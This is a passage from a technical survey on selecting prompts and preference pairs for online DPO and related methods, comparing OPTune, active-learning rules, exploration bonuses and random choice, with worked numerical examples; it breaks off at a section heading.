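Chen and colleagues based the selection rule on an analysis of reward gains. They split the prompts in half by the reward of the preferred response in one round, then measured how much each prompt's reward had risen by the next round. The lower-reward half accounted for 68.6% of the total gain. They concluded that a prompt with a low reward in one round is more likely to produce a high-reward response in the next.

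Regression to the mean could produce the same split. Some responses score badly because the policy happened to sample one of its worse answers. A new response to the same prompt will usually score higher, even if the policy hasn't improved. Likewise, when the first response was unusually good for that policy, a new one will usually score lower.

As an illustration, suppose that all prompts are alike, that rewards vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, and that a round of training raises the average by 2.15. In a normal distribution, the lower half lies 0.80 below the average and the upper half 0.80 above it. The lower half therefore gains 2.95 on average and the upper half 1.35, so the lower half's share is

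$$\frac{2.15 + 0.80}{2 \times 2.15} = \frac{2.95}{4.30} \approx 69\%$$

The improvement of 2.15 was chosen to match the reported share, not estimated from the paper's data. In the illustration, both halves have the same expected reward in the next round, so a low reward predicts a larger gain but not a better response. The reported split therefore doesn't establish any difference between the prompts.

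Each prompt has two responses, so one could separate luck from lasting differences between prompts by ranking them on the first response's reward and measuring the gain from the second. If all prompts are alike, the lower half's share of the gain should fall to 50%. If it stayed near 69%, low-reward prompts would really have more to gain. Even then, this wouldn't show that new responses to those prompts caused the gain, because training on other prompts also improves the policy.

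OPTune could still be useful even if luck alone determines which prompts fall in the lower half by reward. Regenerating that half discards unlucky responses and keeps lucky ones, which improves the training set. The table extends the illustration to the average reward of the training responses, relative to the previous round's average.

| Improvement in the policy's average reward | Regenerate all | Regenerate the lowest half | Regenerate a random half |
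|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 2.15 | 1.48 | 1.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Choosing which prompts to regenerate by reward beats choosing them at random in both rows, even though every prompt is the same. When the policy is improving quickly, even the old responses that happened to be good are worse than what it would now generate, so regenerating all of them gives the best data. When it is improving slowly, keeping those good responses is better than replacing them. This is a plausible reason for the method to work, since Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the preferred response matters most for DPO.

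However, some of the lucky responses are ones that the reward model overrates. If half the variance in rewards comes from the reward model's errors, the retained half in the illustration will be overrated by 0.40 on average, which is half of its apparent advantage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on an accurate reward model. Reusing the same pairs for several rounds increases that dependence, because an overrated response can stay in the training set as long as its score remains high.

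### Comparing rewards between prompts

Ranking prompts by reward also assumes that a reward of 2 means the same for one prompt as for another. Preference pairs can't establish this, because adding a constant to all of one prompt's rewards doesn't change how well the reward model fits the human choices. In the example, adding 3 to both of the proof's original rewards would change them from −0.9 and −1.4 to 2.1 and 1.6. OPTune would then reuse the proof and regenerate the meal plan.

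In practice, these constants are not entirely arbitrary, because a reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt. It may learn to give certain faults, such as repetition or an unfinished answer, a low score on any prompt. Ranking prompts by reward would then be useful, although the Bradley-Terry model doesn't guarantee this. But the reward model may also score some subjects or formats consistently lower, and the method would then keep regenerating responses to those prompts for no good reason.

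A developer could avoid the problem by ranking prompts on a difference between rewards for the same prompt, such as the current response's reward minus the average reward of the SFT model's responses. The constant cancels in that difference, as it does in the weighted loss, which uses only the reward gap within each pair.

Even if rewards were comparable, a low one wouldn't show that a prompt is worth regenerating. Hu, Mehra and Mussmann (2026) make this point in *SPROUT* about group-based training of image models. Such methods generate several images per prompt, subtract the group's average reward from each image's reward, and divide by the standard deviation, so the prompt's overall reward level doesn't directly affect the update. It doesn't in ordinary DPO either, which uses only which of the two responses has the higher reward. A prompt with two equally bad responses gives the policy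 little to learn from, yet OPTune ranks it near the top for regeneration.

The prompts may also be too hard for the policy. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) tested Selective DPO, which drops the most difficult pairs from a fixed dataset. The resulting models were more confident in their responses to test prompts, and their implicit rewards classified pairs more accurately. When 3-billion-parameter models ranked the difficulty of examples for a 7-billion-parameter model, results were worse, which suggests that difficulty depends on the model being trained.

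*Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* reports mixed results from an independent test of Selective DPO. Compared with ordinary DPO, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 36.8% to 39.2% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 25.2% to 20.7%. The experiments used fixed pairs whose preferred responses may be far beyond the policy's ability. OPTune's new pairs contain only the policy's own responses, so a hard prompt is more likely to waste generation compute than to harm the policy.

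### Does a wide gap make a pair useful?

A wide reward gap suggests that the label is reliable. If the reward model gives one response a 55% chance of beating the other, and that estimate is accurate, about 45% of such labels would be wrong. A gap of 3 corresponds to a chance of about 95%, so only about 5% of labels would be wrong.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, object that the reward gap ignores what the policy has already learned. Even a reliably labelled pair adds little to training if the policy already strongly favours the better response. The usual reply is that DPO accounts for this automatically, because it gives a pair less gradient weight as the policy learns it.

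That reply is weaker for OPTune, because resetting the reference model restores every pair's gradient weight to one half, even for pairs the policy learned in earlier rounds. Zhang and colleagues also show that the weight stays close to one half when the policy moves little from a frequently refreshed reference model. OPTune's reward-gap weight could then become the main reason some pairs count more than others, and a reused pair with a wide gap would get just as much extra weight in the third round as in the first.

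*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing which pairs to label in iterative preference training and found that pairs with small margins were generally better than pairs with large margins or random pairs. The margin here is the difference in the DPO policy's own implicit rewards before anyone labels the pair, whereas the gap in OPTune comes from a separate reward model. This finding could therefore hold alongside Chen and colleagues' finding in favor of wide gaps, in which case the most useful pairs would be those that the reward model scores far apart and the policy scores close together.

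Evidence from fixed datasets is mixed on how much the gap between chosen and rejected responses matters. Pan and colleagues gained little from widening it, while *Olmo 3* found a large difference critical. OPTune's weights differ by at most a factor of two, so its loss favors wide gaps only modestly, and the weighting alone is unlikely to change the results much.

### Later methods that choose before generating

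Zhang and colleagues developed DOTA, another way to choose prompts before generating responses. It groups similar prompts, generates responses to a few from each group, and measures how much more probable the rejected response is than the preferred one under the policy. It then generates more responses for groups where this difference is large, while still sampling the others occasionally.

Unlike OPTune, DOTA trains only on the selected pairs, so it saves computing in training as well as in generation. In the table, each selective method trains on 30% of the pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Less-is-More, an earlier method, generates pairs for every prompt and keeps those with large margins according to both the reward model and the policy. Scores are averaged over three training runs and nine benchmarks with objective answers, and computing is in units of $10^{18}$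 operations.

| Method | Llama-3-8B score | Computing | Qwen3-4B score | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 39.3 | 5.8 | 49.4 | 3.3 |
| Less-is-More | 41.6 | 11.3 | 51.5 | 6.8 |
| DOTA | 42.8 | 6.0 | 52.6 | 3.4 |
| All prompts | 42.4 | 19.8 | 52.9 | 11.0 |

DOTA roughly matched training on all prompts with less than a third of the computation. OPTune would save less when regenerating the same share of prompts, because the policy would still train on every pair. Based on Chen and colleagues' timings, regenerating 30% of the prompts would make a later round about twice as fast.

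The results also qualify Zhang and colleagues' criticism of reward gaps. Less-is-More recovered well over half of the difference between random selection and full training on both models, so a rule based partly on reward gaps did identify useful pairs. Its main disadvantage was that it had to generate all the responses first. When Zhang and colleagues used reward gaps to group the prompts for DOTA, DOTA scored 40.6 with Llama-3-8B, still better than random selection. None of these comparisons tests OPTune's rule of choosing the prompts with the lowest rewards.

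*Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* describes a more similar method, MetaAPO, which combines selective generation with learned weights. For each pair in a fixed dataset, it calculates how strongly the policy favours the preferred response, relative to the reference model. A small neural network converts this score into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The policy then generates new responses to the prompt with probability $1-w$. When it does, training uses both the old pair, with weight $w$, and the new pair, with weight $1-w$.

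The network learns to raise $w$ when the policy fits the old pair better than the new one, and to lower it otherwise. MetaAPO therefore tends to generate responses for prompts where the policy fits the existing data poorly. The method avoids comparing raw rewards between prompts, but the policy's scores may still vary with the prompt and the lengths of the responses.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the paper replaced parts of the method one at a time. These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates.

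| Version | Prompts with new responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned selection and learned weights | 58.4% | 43.2% |
| Fixed threshold for selection | 53.3% | 42.9% |
| Random selection | 50.0% | 38.5% |
| New responses for all prompts | 100% | 42.0% |
| Learned selection, equal weights | 67.1% | 37.7% |

A fixed threshold did almost as well as learned selection, so the choice of score seems to matter more than learning how to use it. Random selection lowered performance by nearly 5 points. Giving the old and new pairs equal weight lowered it even more, which supports Chen and colleagues' broader idea that some pairs should get more weight than others. But MetaAPO's weights can vary from 0 to 1 and set the balance between old and new responses, so the result provides little evidence about weighting by reward gap.

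*SPROUT* addresses practical limits of OPTune, though so far only for image models. OPTune can't rank a prompt until the language model has responded to it at least once. Hu and colleagues instead train a small predictor to estimate, from a prompt's text alone, how large an update its images will produce. After every training step, the predictor learns from the updates that the chosen prompts produced, so its estimates need no extra images.

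OPTune also applies a strict cut-off, so a prompt with high rewards may never return. *SPROUT* gives every prompt some chance of selection and raises that chance when the prediction is higher. With the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, this method matched the final score of uniform random selection with about 44% as many training iterations. Generating and scoring images took about 56% of each iteration, so running fewer iterations reduced both generation and training. The result may not carry over to preference pairs for text, because each prompt usually contributes one comparison instead of a group of scored images.

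## Other ways to measure which prompts and pairs are informative

OPTune uses rewards to decide which prompts need new responses. Other methods select pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, pairs unlike those already labelled, or untried responses. Many aim to reduce labelling rather than generation, and some generate far more responses than they use. Their selection criteria also differ, so a pair near the top of one ranking can be near the bottom of another.

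### Pairs the policy is confident about

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, used two measures to choose which pairs to label in online DPO. One is the entropy, or spread, of the policy's responses to a prompt, estimated from $N$ samples:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x)$$

The other measure is the gap between the implicit rewards of two responses:

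$$\beta\,\big|h(y_1) - h(y_2)\big|$$

Muldrew and colleagues label the pairs with the largest gaps. The policy gives one response in each of these pairs a high chance of winning, so a label that favours the other response causes a large update. Suppose $\beta = 0.2$ and the log-ratios are 6 and −4. The gap is $0.2 \times (6 - (-4)) = 2$, and the policy gives the first response an 88% chance of winning. If the labeller prefers the second response, the pair has a gradient weight of 0.88. If the labeller prefers the first, the weight is 0.12. A pair with no gap has a weight of 0.5 whichever response the labeller prefers.

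The combined rule uses both measures. On TL;DR summarisation, each round works as follows:

1. Sample 8,192 prompts and keep the 2,048 with the highest entropy.
2. Generate two responses to each of these prompts.
3. Send the 128 pairs with the largest gaps to GPT-4 for labelling.
4. Retrain the starting model on all the pairs labelled so far.

The other task was to complete film reviews positively. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over nine runs, against the starting model's reviews or human-written summaries.

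| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Largest gap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| TL;DR | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| TL;DR | 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| TL;DR | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

On film reviews, 512 labels chosen with both measures did about as well as 768 chosen at random, a reduction of one third. On TL;DR, 384 labels chosen by the largest gap did slightly better than 512 random ones, but the standard errors were about one point, so that reduction is less certain. Both policies had fewer than a billion parameters.

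The gap is no help in the first round, because the policy still equals the reference model and every implicit reward is zero. Entropy adds up over tokens, so it favours prompts with long answers. A 200-token response in which every token had a probability of 80% contributes 45 to the sum, while a 50-token response at 50% per token contributes 35, even though the policy gave each token in the longer response a higher probability.

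### Pairs unlike those already labelled

A second label on nearly the same kind of pair adds little. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, therefore look for pairs that would change the model in a new direction. For each candidate pair, they compute $\phi$, the difference between the gradients of the two implicit rewards with respect to the model's parameters. They then choose the pair with the largest value of

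$$\sqrt{\phi^\top V^{-1} \phi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{i} \phi_i \phi_i^\top$$

The matrix $V$ records the directions of the pairs chosen so far, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. For example, with two parameters and $\lambda = 1$, pairs with $\phi = (1, 0)$ and $\phi = (0, 1)$ both start with a score of 1. Once the method has chosen the first, another pair pointing the same way scores 0.71, while the second still scores 1. The method updates $V$ after every choice, so a single batch doesn't fill up with near-duplicates. The optimal-design sampler discussed earlier uses similar geometry but needs suitable features in advance, whereas this method gets them from the policy's own gradients.

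Gradients for a whole language model would be too large to store, so Lin and colleagues compute them only for a small set of added parameters and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scale the gradients to the same magnitude, which would otherwise vary with the length of the response. The theory behind the rule bounds the error in the estimated reward difference, but the proof covers very wide fully connected networks, not the transformers that language models use.

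Lin and colleagues tested three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on summarisation and question answering. In each round, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the method chose 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs to label. Their rule generally led to higher rewards than random choice or the rule of Muldrew and colleagues, although the methods ended with similar rewards on TL;DR with Llama-2-7B. A reward model supplied the labels and also scored the final responses to 100 prompts, so the experiment shows how quickly the policy learned the reward model's preferences under each rule, and these may differ from people's preferences.

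Another of their experiments suggests that no list of informative pairs suits every model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of examples, then trained both versions separately on three preference datasets. One version got its best win rate from the dataset that gave the other its worst.

### Using an expensive labeller to train a cheap one

Training an inexpensive evaluator on a small set of expert labels, then using it to label everything else, can reduce the number of expert labels needed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama-2-7B in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*. The model wrote four responses to each of 16,800 prompts. GPT scored a small subset, and an evaluator trained on those scores rated the rest. The best and worst responses to each prompt then became a pair for DPO.

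To choose the subset, they used a method called k-center, which picks examples that cover the whole collection as evenly as possible. If $f(x)$ is the model's internal representation of an example, the method looks for a set $S$ of $n$ examples that minimises

$$\max_{i}\; \min_{j \in S}\; \lVert f(x_i) - f(x_j) \rVert$$

This is the largest distance from any example to its nearest chosen one. An exact solution is impractical, so the method repeatedly adds the example farthest from those already chosen. With examples at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line and a budget of two, it might start at 0 and then add 10, leaving every example within 2 of a chosen one. A random choice could pick 0 and 1, leaving the examples at 9 and 10 at least 8 away from a chosen one.

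With 1,700 queries, covering about 2.5% of the responses, the evaluator could label roughly nine times as many pairs as it had training examples. DPO on about 15,000 of these pairs improved the AlpacaEval score by more than one point. When Chen and colleagues used the GPT scores directly as training labels, with the same number of queries, the score improved by less than 0.1 points.

Most of this gain came from training an evaluator, not from choosing its examples carefully. On AlpacaEval, random queries added 1.18 points, while k-center added 1.33 when it compared only the prompts and 1.24 when it compared prompts and responses together. These figures varied by more than half a point between runs. k-center's advantage was somewhat clearer on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where it added 1.26 to 1.38 points and random queries added 1.00.

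When the number of queries rose to 4,800, the evaluator became more accurate, but the AlpacaEval gain fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that a noisier evaluator protects the policy from over-optimisation, but variation between runs could also explain the drop.

### Bonuses for untried responses

The methods above can choose only among responses that the policy writes. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that relying on these responses can fail when good ones are rare. In their example, a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference model almost never gives the better one. Online DPO then has a substantial chance of missing it for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 6 rounds when $\beta = 0.05$ and about 134,000 when $\beta = 0.01$.

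Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\sum_{i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{(i)} + \alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\tilde{y}_i$ is a response from the reference model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Minimising the extra term shifts probability from the reference model's usual responses to others. Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 39.9% and 0.1%, and the data contain only comparisons of A with B. A policy with probabilities of 54%, 35.9% and 10.1% has the same ratio of A to B, and therefore the same DPO loss, but a lower XPO loss. In 20 samples, this policy has an 88% chance of producing C at least once, compared with 2% for the reference model.

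Offline DPO can shift probability in the same way by accident, but XPO does so deliberately because the next round samples those responses and gets labels for them.

The number of labels XPO needs depends on how well the best possible dataset could cover good policies, not on how well the reference model's responses cover them. In a small experiment by Xie and colleagues, XPO matched versions of DPO without XPO's bonus while using much less preference data.

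*Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same bonus term. In each of three rounds, the policy writes one new response to each prompt, and a small preference model ranks it against the two responses in UltraFeedback. The best and worst become the training pair, while the bonus lowers the new response's probability. Starting from Zephyr-7B, SELM reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 24.3%, compared with 22.2% for the same procedure without the bonus. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rates were 34.7% and 33.2%. The bonus added almost no computation. It made no difference when it was very small and stopped helping when it was too large.

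XPO and SELM apply the same bonus however much is already known about a response. DEPO, which Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes the bonus depend on past comparisons:

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y) - h(y')] + b\big), \qquad b = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}$$

The policy generates $y$, and a recent copy of the policy generates $y'$. The vector $\psi$ is the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses. As in ActiveDPO, $V$ records the directions that earlier pairs covered, so $b$ is large for pairs unlike the earlier ones. DEPO adds $b$ to the training objective instead of using it to choose pairs.

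With equal numbers of training rounds, Llama-3-8B reached an AlpacaEval score of 36.1 with DPO, 38.2 with XPO and 41.6 with DEPO. On medium-difficulty programming problems, where tests supplied the preferences, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 14.5% with DPO, 15.2% with XPO and 18.8% with DEPO. But doubling the weight of the bonus cut the win rate on AlpacaEval prompts, as judged by the training preference model, from 92.8% to 89.6%, below DPO's 91.2%.

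It is less clear that directed exploration caused these gains. To save time, the implementation applies the bonus to stored responses. For these, $b$ is a fixed number, so it can affect training only by changing the slope of the sigmoid. For a response whose log-ratio is zero, raising $b$ from 0 to 1 lowers the slope from 0.25 to 0.20, so an unfamiliar pair has slightly less influence than a familiar one.

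The experiments also depart from XPO's theory, which recommends comparing a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. DEPO did better when both came from the current policy, with a win rate of 92.5% compared with 91.7%. As the policy improves, comparisons with the reference model probably become too easy for it to learn much from.

### Weighting old pairs by how likely the policy is to write them

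Instead of collecting new pairs, a developer can give more weight to the old ones that most resemble the policy's own output. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) do this in *WPO*, short for weighted preference optimization. They multiply each pair's DPO loss by $w(y_w)\,w(y_l)$, where

$$w(y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

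The numerator is the probability of the token at position $t$, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The denominator is the average probability of a token that the policy would sample at that position. Dividing by it prevents a response from getting a low weight just because many continuations were reasonable.

Suppose that at every position the policy chooses between one token with a probability of 90% and another with 10%. A typical response from the policy contains the rare token at one position in ten and has a weight of 0.88. A response from another model that contains it at four positions in ten has a weight of 0.46. A pair of typical responses has a combined weight of 0.78, while a pair of the unusual ones has 0.21, about a quarter as much.

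WPO needs no new responses or labels, and it beat DPO by up to 5.6 percentage points on AlpacaEval. However, it can't supply responses that the dataset lacks. It may also work poorly for weak models, because it gives less weight to responses that the policy would rarely write. Sun and colleagues found that Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B learned more from other models' responses than from their own.

### Prompts on which every response gets the same score

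When a program checks the answers, all the responses to a prompt often receive the same score. DPO then has no preferred and rejected response to compare. In GRPO, every reward equals the group's average, so the prompt contributes nothing to the policy-gradient update. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all succeed or all fail is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n$$

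With eight attempts, the chance that all succeed or all fail is 0.8% for a problem the policy solves half the time, 43% at a success rate of 90%, and 92% at 99%. So more attempts are wasted as the policy gets better at its training problems.

*DAPO* (2025) generates responses to extra prompts and discards prompts whose responses all get the same score, until the batch is full. Every remaining prompt then contributes to the update, but the method has to generate more responses. If 60% of prompts are discarded, filling a batch takes 2.5 times as many.

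*Act Only When It Pays* (2025) avoids some of this computation by predicting which prompts will be useless. Prompts whose responses all get the same score tend to have uniform scores again on the next pass through the data. If a prompt's last $z$ visits all produced uniform scores, the method skips it with probability $1 - q^z$, where $q$ is between 0 and 1. With $q = 0.5$, the chance of skipping is 50% after one such visit and 88% after three. This made generation up to 2.4 times faster and overall training up to 2.0 times faster, with no loss of accuracy.

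*Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning of Reasoning Models?* (2025) predicts each problem's success rate from past attempts. It keeps a probability distribution over the rate and updates it after each round of attempts. If all rates are equally plausible at the start, six successes in eight attempts give an estimate of 70%. The method draws a random value from each problem's distribution and chooses problems whose values are near a target such as 50%. Problems with little history have wide distributions, so they still get chosen sometimes.

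This approach only partly applies to preference tuning. A reward model gives scores with many decimal places, so exact ties are rare, and a developer would have to decide how small a difference counts as a tie. Ties occur more often with a judge that gives whole-number scores, such as the evaluator that Chen and colleagues trained to score responses from 0 to 5.

### Confident mistakes or uncertain pairs

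The methods conflict most clearly over whether to choose pairs with large or small gaps in the policy's implicit reward. Muldrew and colleagues label the pairs with the largest gaps, while Yang and colleagues found that pairs with small gaps were generally better. OPTune also favours large gaps, but measures them using a separate reward model's scores.

Whether pairs with a large implicit gap are useful depends on how often the policy ranks them correctly. For a gap of 2, the gradient weight is 0.12 when the label agrees with the policy and 0.88 when it doesn't. If the policy is right only half the time, the average weight is 0.5, the same as for a pair with no gap, but most of the weight is on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. If the policy is right 88% of the time, as its confidence implies, the average falls to 0.21. Labelling pairs with large gaps therefore makes sense early in training,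 while the policy's confidence is unreliable.

Lin and colleagues report results that fit this explanation. With Llama-2-7B, the rule that favours large gaps did well in the first round but did worse than random choice later. They suggest that by then the policy already ranked most of those pairs correctly, so labelling them taught it little.

Large gaps also make training more sensitive to wrong labels. When a label contradicts a confident policy, DPO gives the pair a high weight whether the policy or the labeller is wrong. Muldrew and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each label the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same label both times for more than 90% of the pairs, and GPT-3.5 for only about 60%. If errors are independent, these rates imply that at most about 5% of GPT-4's labels are wrong, and about 28% of GPT-3.5's. The table shows how these error rates would affect pairs with large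 gaps.

| Policy ranks the pair correctly | Wrong labels | Share of contradicting labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 5% | 5% |
| 50% of the time | 28% | 28% |
| 88% of the time | 5% | 28% |
| 88% of the time | 28% | 74% |

In the last row, the strongest updates would mostly teach the policy the labeller's mistakes.

Choosing uncertain pairs can yield noisy labels. The policy may be unsure because it hasn't learned which response is better, or because the two are about equally good. In the second case the label is close to a coin flip, and more labels won't help much. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) separates these cases by estimating how much a label would reveal about the model's parameters. One approximation uses several versions of the preference model and subtracts the average entropy of their predictions from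 the entropy of their average prediction.

If every version gives the first response a 50% chance of winning, the average prediction and each version's own prediction both have an entropy of 1 bit, so the label would reveal nothing about which versions are right. If half the versions give it a 95% chance and the other half 5%, the average prediction is still 50%, but each version's own entropy is only 0.29 bits. The label would then provide about 0.71 bits of information, because it would indicate which versions are wrong.

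*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) sends the labeller cases where the model is uncertain and cases where it is confident but possibly wrong. The model answers each reasoning problem several times, and the method counts how often it reaches the same final answer. The labeller receives problems with little agreement, along with some high-agreement problems whose representations are far from those of problems the labeller has already confirmed. For the remaining high-agreement problems, the most common answer becomes the preferred response and the least common the rejected one, with no outside label.

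Over four rounds, one model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.5% to 43.6%, compared with 34.6% when the pairs to label were chosen at random. The selection rule may not account for the whole difference, because the method also trained on pairs the model labelled itself and on new problems it wrote.

The same conflict arises over whole prompts. OPTune would regenerate responses to a prompt that the policy always gets wrong, while *Act Only When It Pays* tends to skip it. Regenerating is better than skipping if the policy is close to a correct answer, but worse if it has no realistic chance of finding one. A low reward can occur in either case, but a long record of failures is some evidence for the second.

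### Choosing before or after generation

Selection can save only the work that comes after it. A rule that needs finished responses can reduce the number of labels needed and the training time, but not the compute already used to generate those responses.

| When the choice happens | What it relies on | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before generation | Rewards or scores from earlier visits | OPTune, *Act Only When It Pays* |
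| Before generation | The prompt's text | *SPROUT* |
| After generation, before labelling | The policy's probabilities or gradients | Muldrew and colleagues, Lin and colleagues |
| After labelling | Scores of the finished responses | *DAPO*, OPTune's weighted loss |

Rules in the third row can be very wasteful when labels are cheap. Random choice generates two responses for each labelled pair. On TL;DR, choosing the largest gaps takes 32 responses per labelled pair, because Muldrew and colleagues generate 2,048 pairs and label 128. ActiveDPO takes 60. The combined rule, a version of which Oh and colleagues tested against random choice, takes more than 500. It estimates the entropy of all 8,192 prompts from eight sampled responses each, so it filters prompts only after generating responses to all of them.

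k-center could work before generation when it compares only the prompts. This would save nothing in the set-up of Chen and colleagues, because the evaluator needs responses to all the prompts anyway. It would save generation for a developer who planned to train only on the chosen prompts.

Rules that rely on earlier visits must account for changes in the policy. The policy may now be able to solve a problem that it always failed 500 updates ago, but a method that has stopped generating responses to that problem cannot detect the change. *Act Only When It Pays* therefore keeps the chance of skipping a prompt below 100%. With $q = 0.5$, a prompt that has had uniform scores five times in a row still has a 3% chance of another attempt at each visit.

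## Whether selection beats random choice

Every selection rule should be judged against random choice, which needs almost no computing and can't systematically favour the wrong pairs. In online DPO, Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a well-known selection rule. Other researchers found benefits in 2025 and 2026, some large, but they used different rules and often responses from other models.

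### Twenty-seven comparisons in online DPO

Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each model was trained for 625 steps of online DPO on 10,000 examples from Anthropic's harmlessness data, its helpfulness data or UltraFeedback. The judges included DeBERTa-v3-large, a small and fairly weak reward model; Beaver-7B, a reward model for safety; Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters; and three sizes of GPT-5. The judge that labelled the training pairs also compared the final policy's responses with those of the SFT model.

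Oh and colleagues compared random choice with a version of Muldrew and colleagues' combined selection rule, based on entropy and implicit reward gaps. They tested both methods in 27 combinations of model, dataset and judge, with three runs per method in each. The table counts the combinations in which each method had the higher average win rate.

| Judge | Random higher | Selection higher | Selection's lead, in points |
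|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 7 | 2 | −36.8 to +22.8 |
| Beaver | 0 | 3 | +0.3 to +21.0 |
| Skywork | 4 | 5 | −20.5 to +18.9 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 | −18.7 to −3.4 |

Random choice did better in 17 of the 27 combinations. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so the total doesn't show that either is better. With GPT-5 judges, however, random choice won all six comparisons. For Qwen3-1.7B on the harmlessness data, it reached 85.1%, compared with 66.4% for selection. The standard deviation between runs was about one point for both methods.

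Selection did have a small advantage in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, which Oh and colleagues tracked to check whether preference tuning had damaged the models' general ability. On the harmlessness data with GPT-5-mini as the judge, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.2 points with selection and by 0.1 to 0.5 points with random choice. They compared the policies after equal numbers of steps, not at equal KL divergence, so the two methods may have stopped at different points on the same trade-off.

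### Collapses in general ability

Selection beat random choice most clearly with Gemma-2B on the harmlessness data. With Beaver as the judge, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under random choice and rose by 0.1 under selection. With DeBERTa, it fell by 12.4 points under random choice and by 0.4 under selection.

A few failed runs probably caused these averages. With Beaver, the random runs had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, which fits one run that lost about 28 points and two that barely changed. The same calculation for every combination suggests that about six of the 81 random runs collapsed this way, compared with three of the 81 selective runs. If both methods were equally prone to collapse, nine collapses would split at least that unevenly about half the time.

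Selection didn't reliably prevent losses in accuracy for Gemma-2B either. On UltraFeedback with Skywork as the judge, its average accuracy fell by 9.6 points with random choice and 9.4 with selection. With DeBERTa as the judge on the same dataset, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with selection but gained 1.1 with random choice.

Collapses also explain much of the spread in win rates. Selection led by more than 10 points in four combinations, and in each, one of the random runs seems to have collapsed. Random choice had its largest lead, 36.8 points, in a combination where a selective run seems to have collapsed.

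Even if selection prevents some collapses, it is a slow way to do so. A cycle of collecting pairs and updating the policy took 20.2 times as long with selection as with random choice. When labels are free, a developer could do about 20 runs with random choice in the time of one selective run and discard any that lost accuracy on the benchmarks.

### Are the policy's own responses informative enough?

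Oh and colleagues suggest that selection adds little because modern models learn so much in pretraining. These models already write varied and relevant responses, so almost any pair is useful for training, and random choice provides what they call "cheap diversity".

If almost any pair were equally useful, the selected pairs should have worked as well as random ones, but selection consistently lost to random choice with GPT-5 judges. The selection rule seems to have chosen worse pairs, perhaps ones with long answers or ones that the policy already ranked correctly.

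Experiments with other selection rules also suggest that some fresh pairs are more useful than others. Asghari and colleagues' online method generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the simulated human raters compare two of them. One version picks the two at random. The other uses 100 small networks to predict how likely each response is to win, and picks the pair on which their predictions vary most. With the same number of labels, the second version reached higher win rates.

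Random choice will sometimes waste a label on two responses that mean nearly the same thing. For example, Asghari and colleagues asked the model whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The networks agreed most on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a label would have given the reward model almost no information. They disagreed most on "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in substance.

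The size of this benefit is hard to judge, because Asghari and colleagues show it only as a gap between curves. Their tenfold reduction in labels is relative to offline RLHF, so it also includes the benefit of labelling fresh responses. But the comparison with random pairs is fairly well controlled. Both versions generated 16 responses and updated the policy in the same way, although the selective version also used a more complex reward network. That network alone did not improve the other methods.

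Lin and colleagues' gradient-based rule also generally beat random choice on fresh pairs, while Muldrew and colleagues' rule did so less consistently. The failure that Oh and colleagues found may therefore be specific to the rule they tested, rather than a problem with selection in general. However, Lin and colleagues expect selection methods to differ less with larger models and very noisy data, which partly supports the explanation based on strong pretraining.

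### Choosing pairs with a large difference in quality

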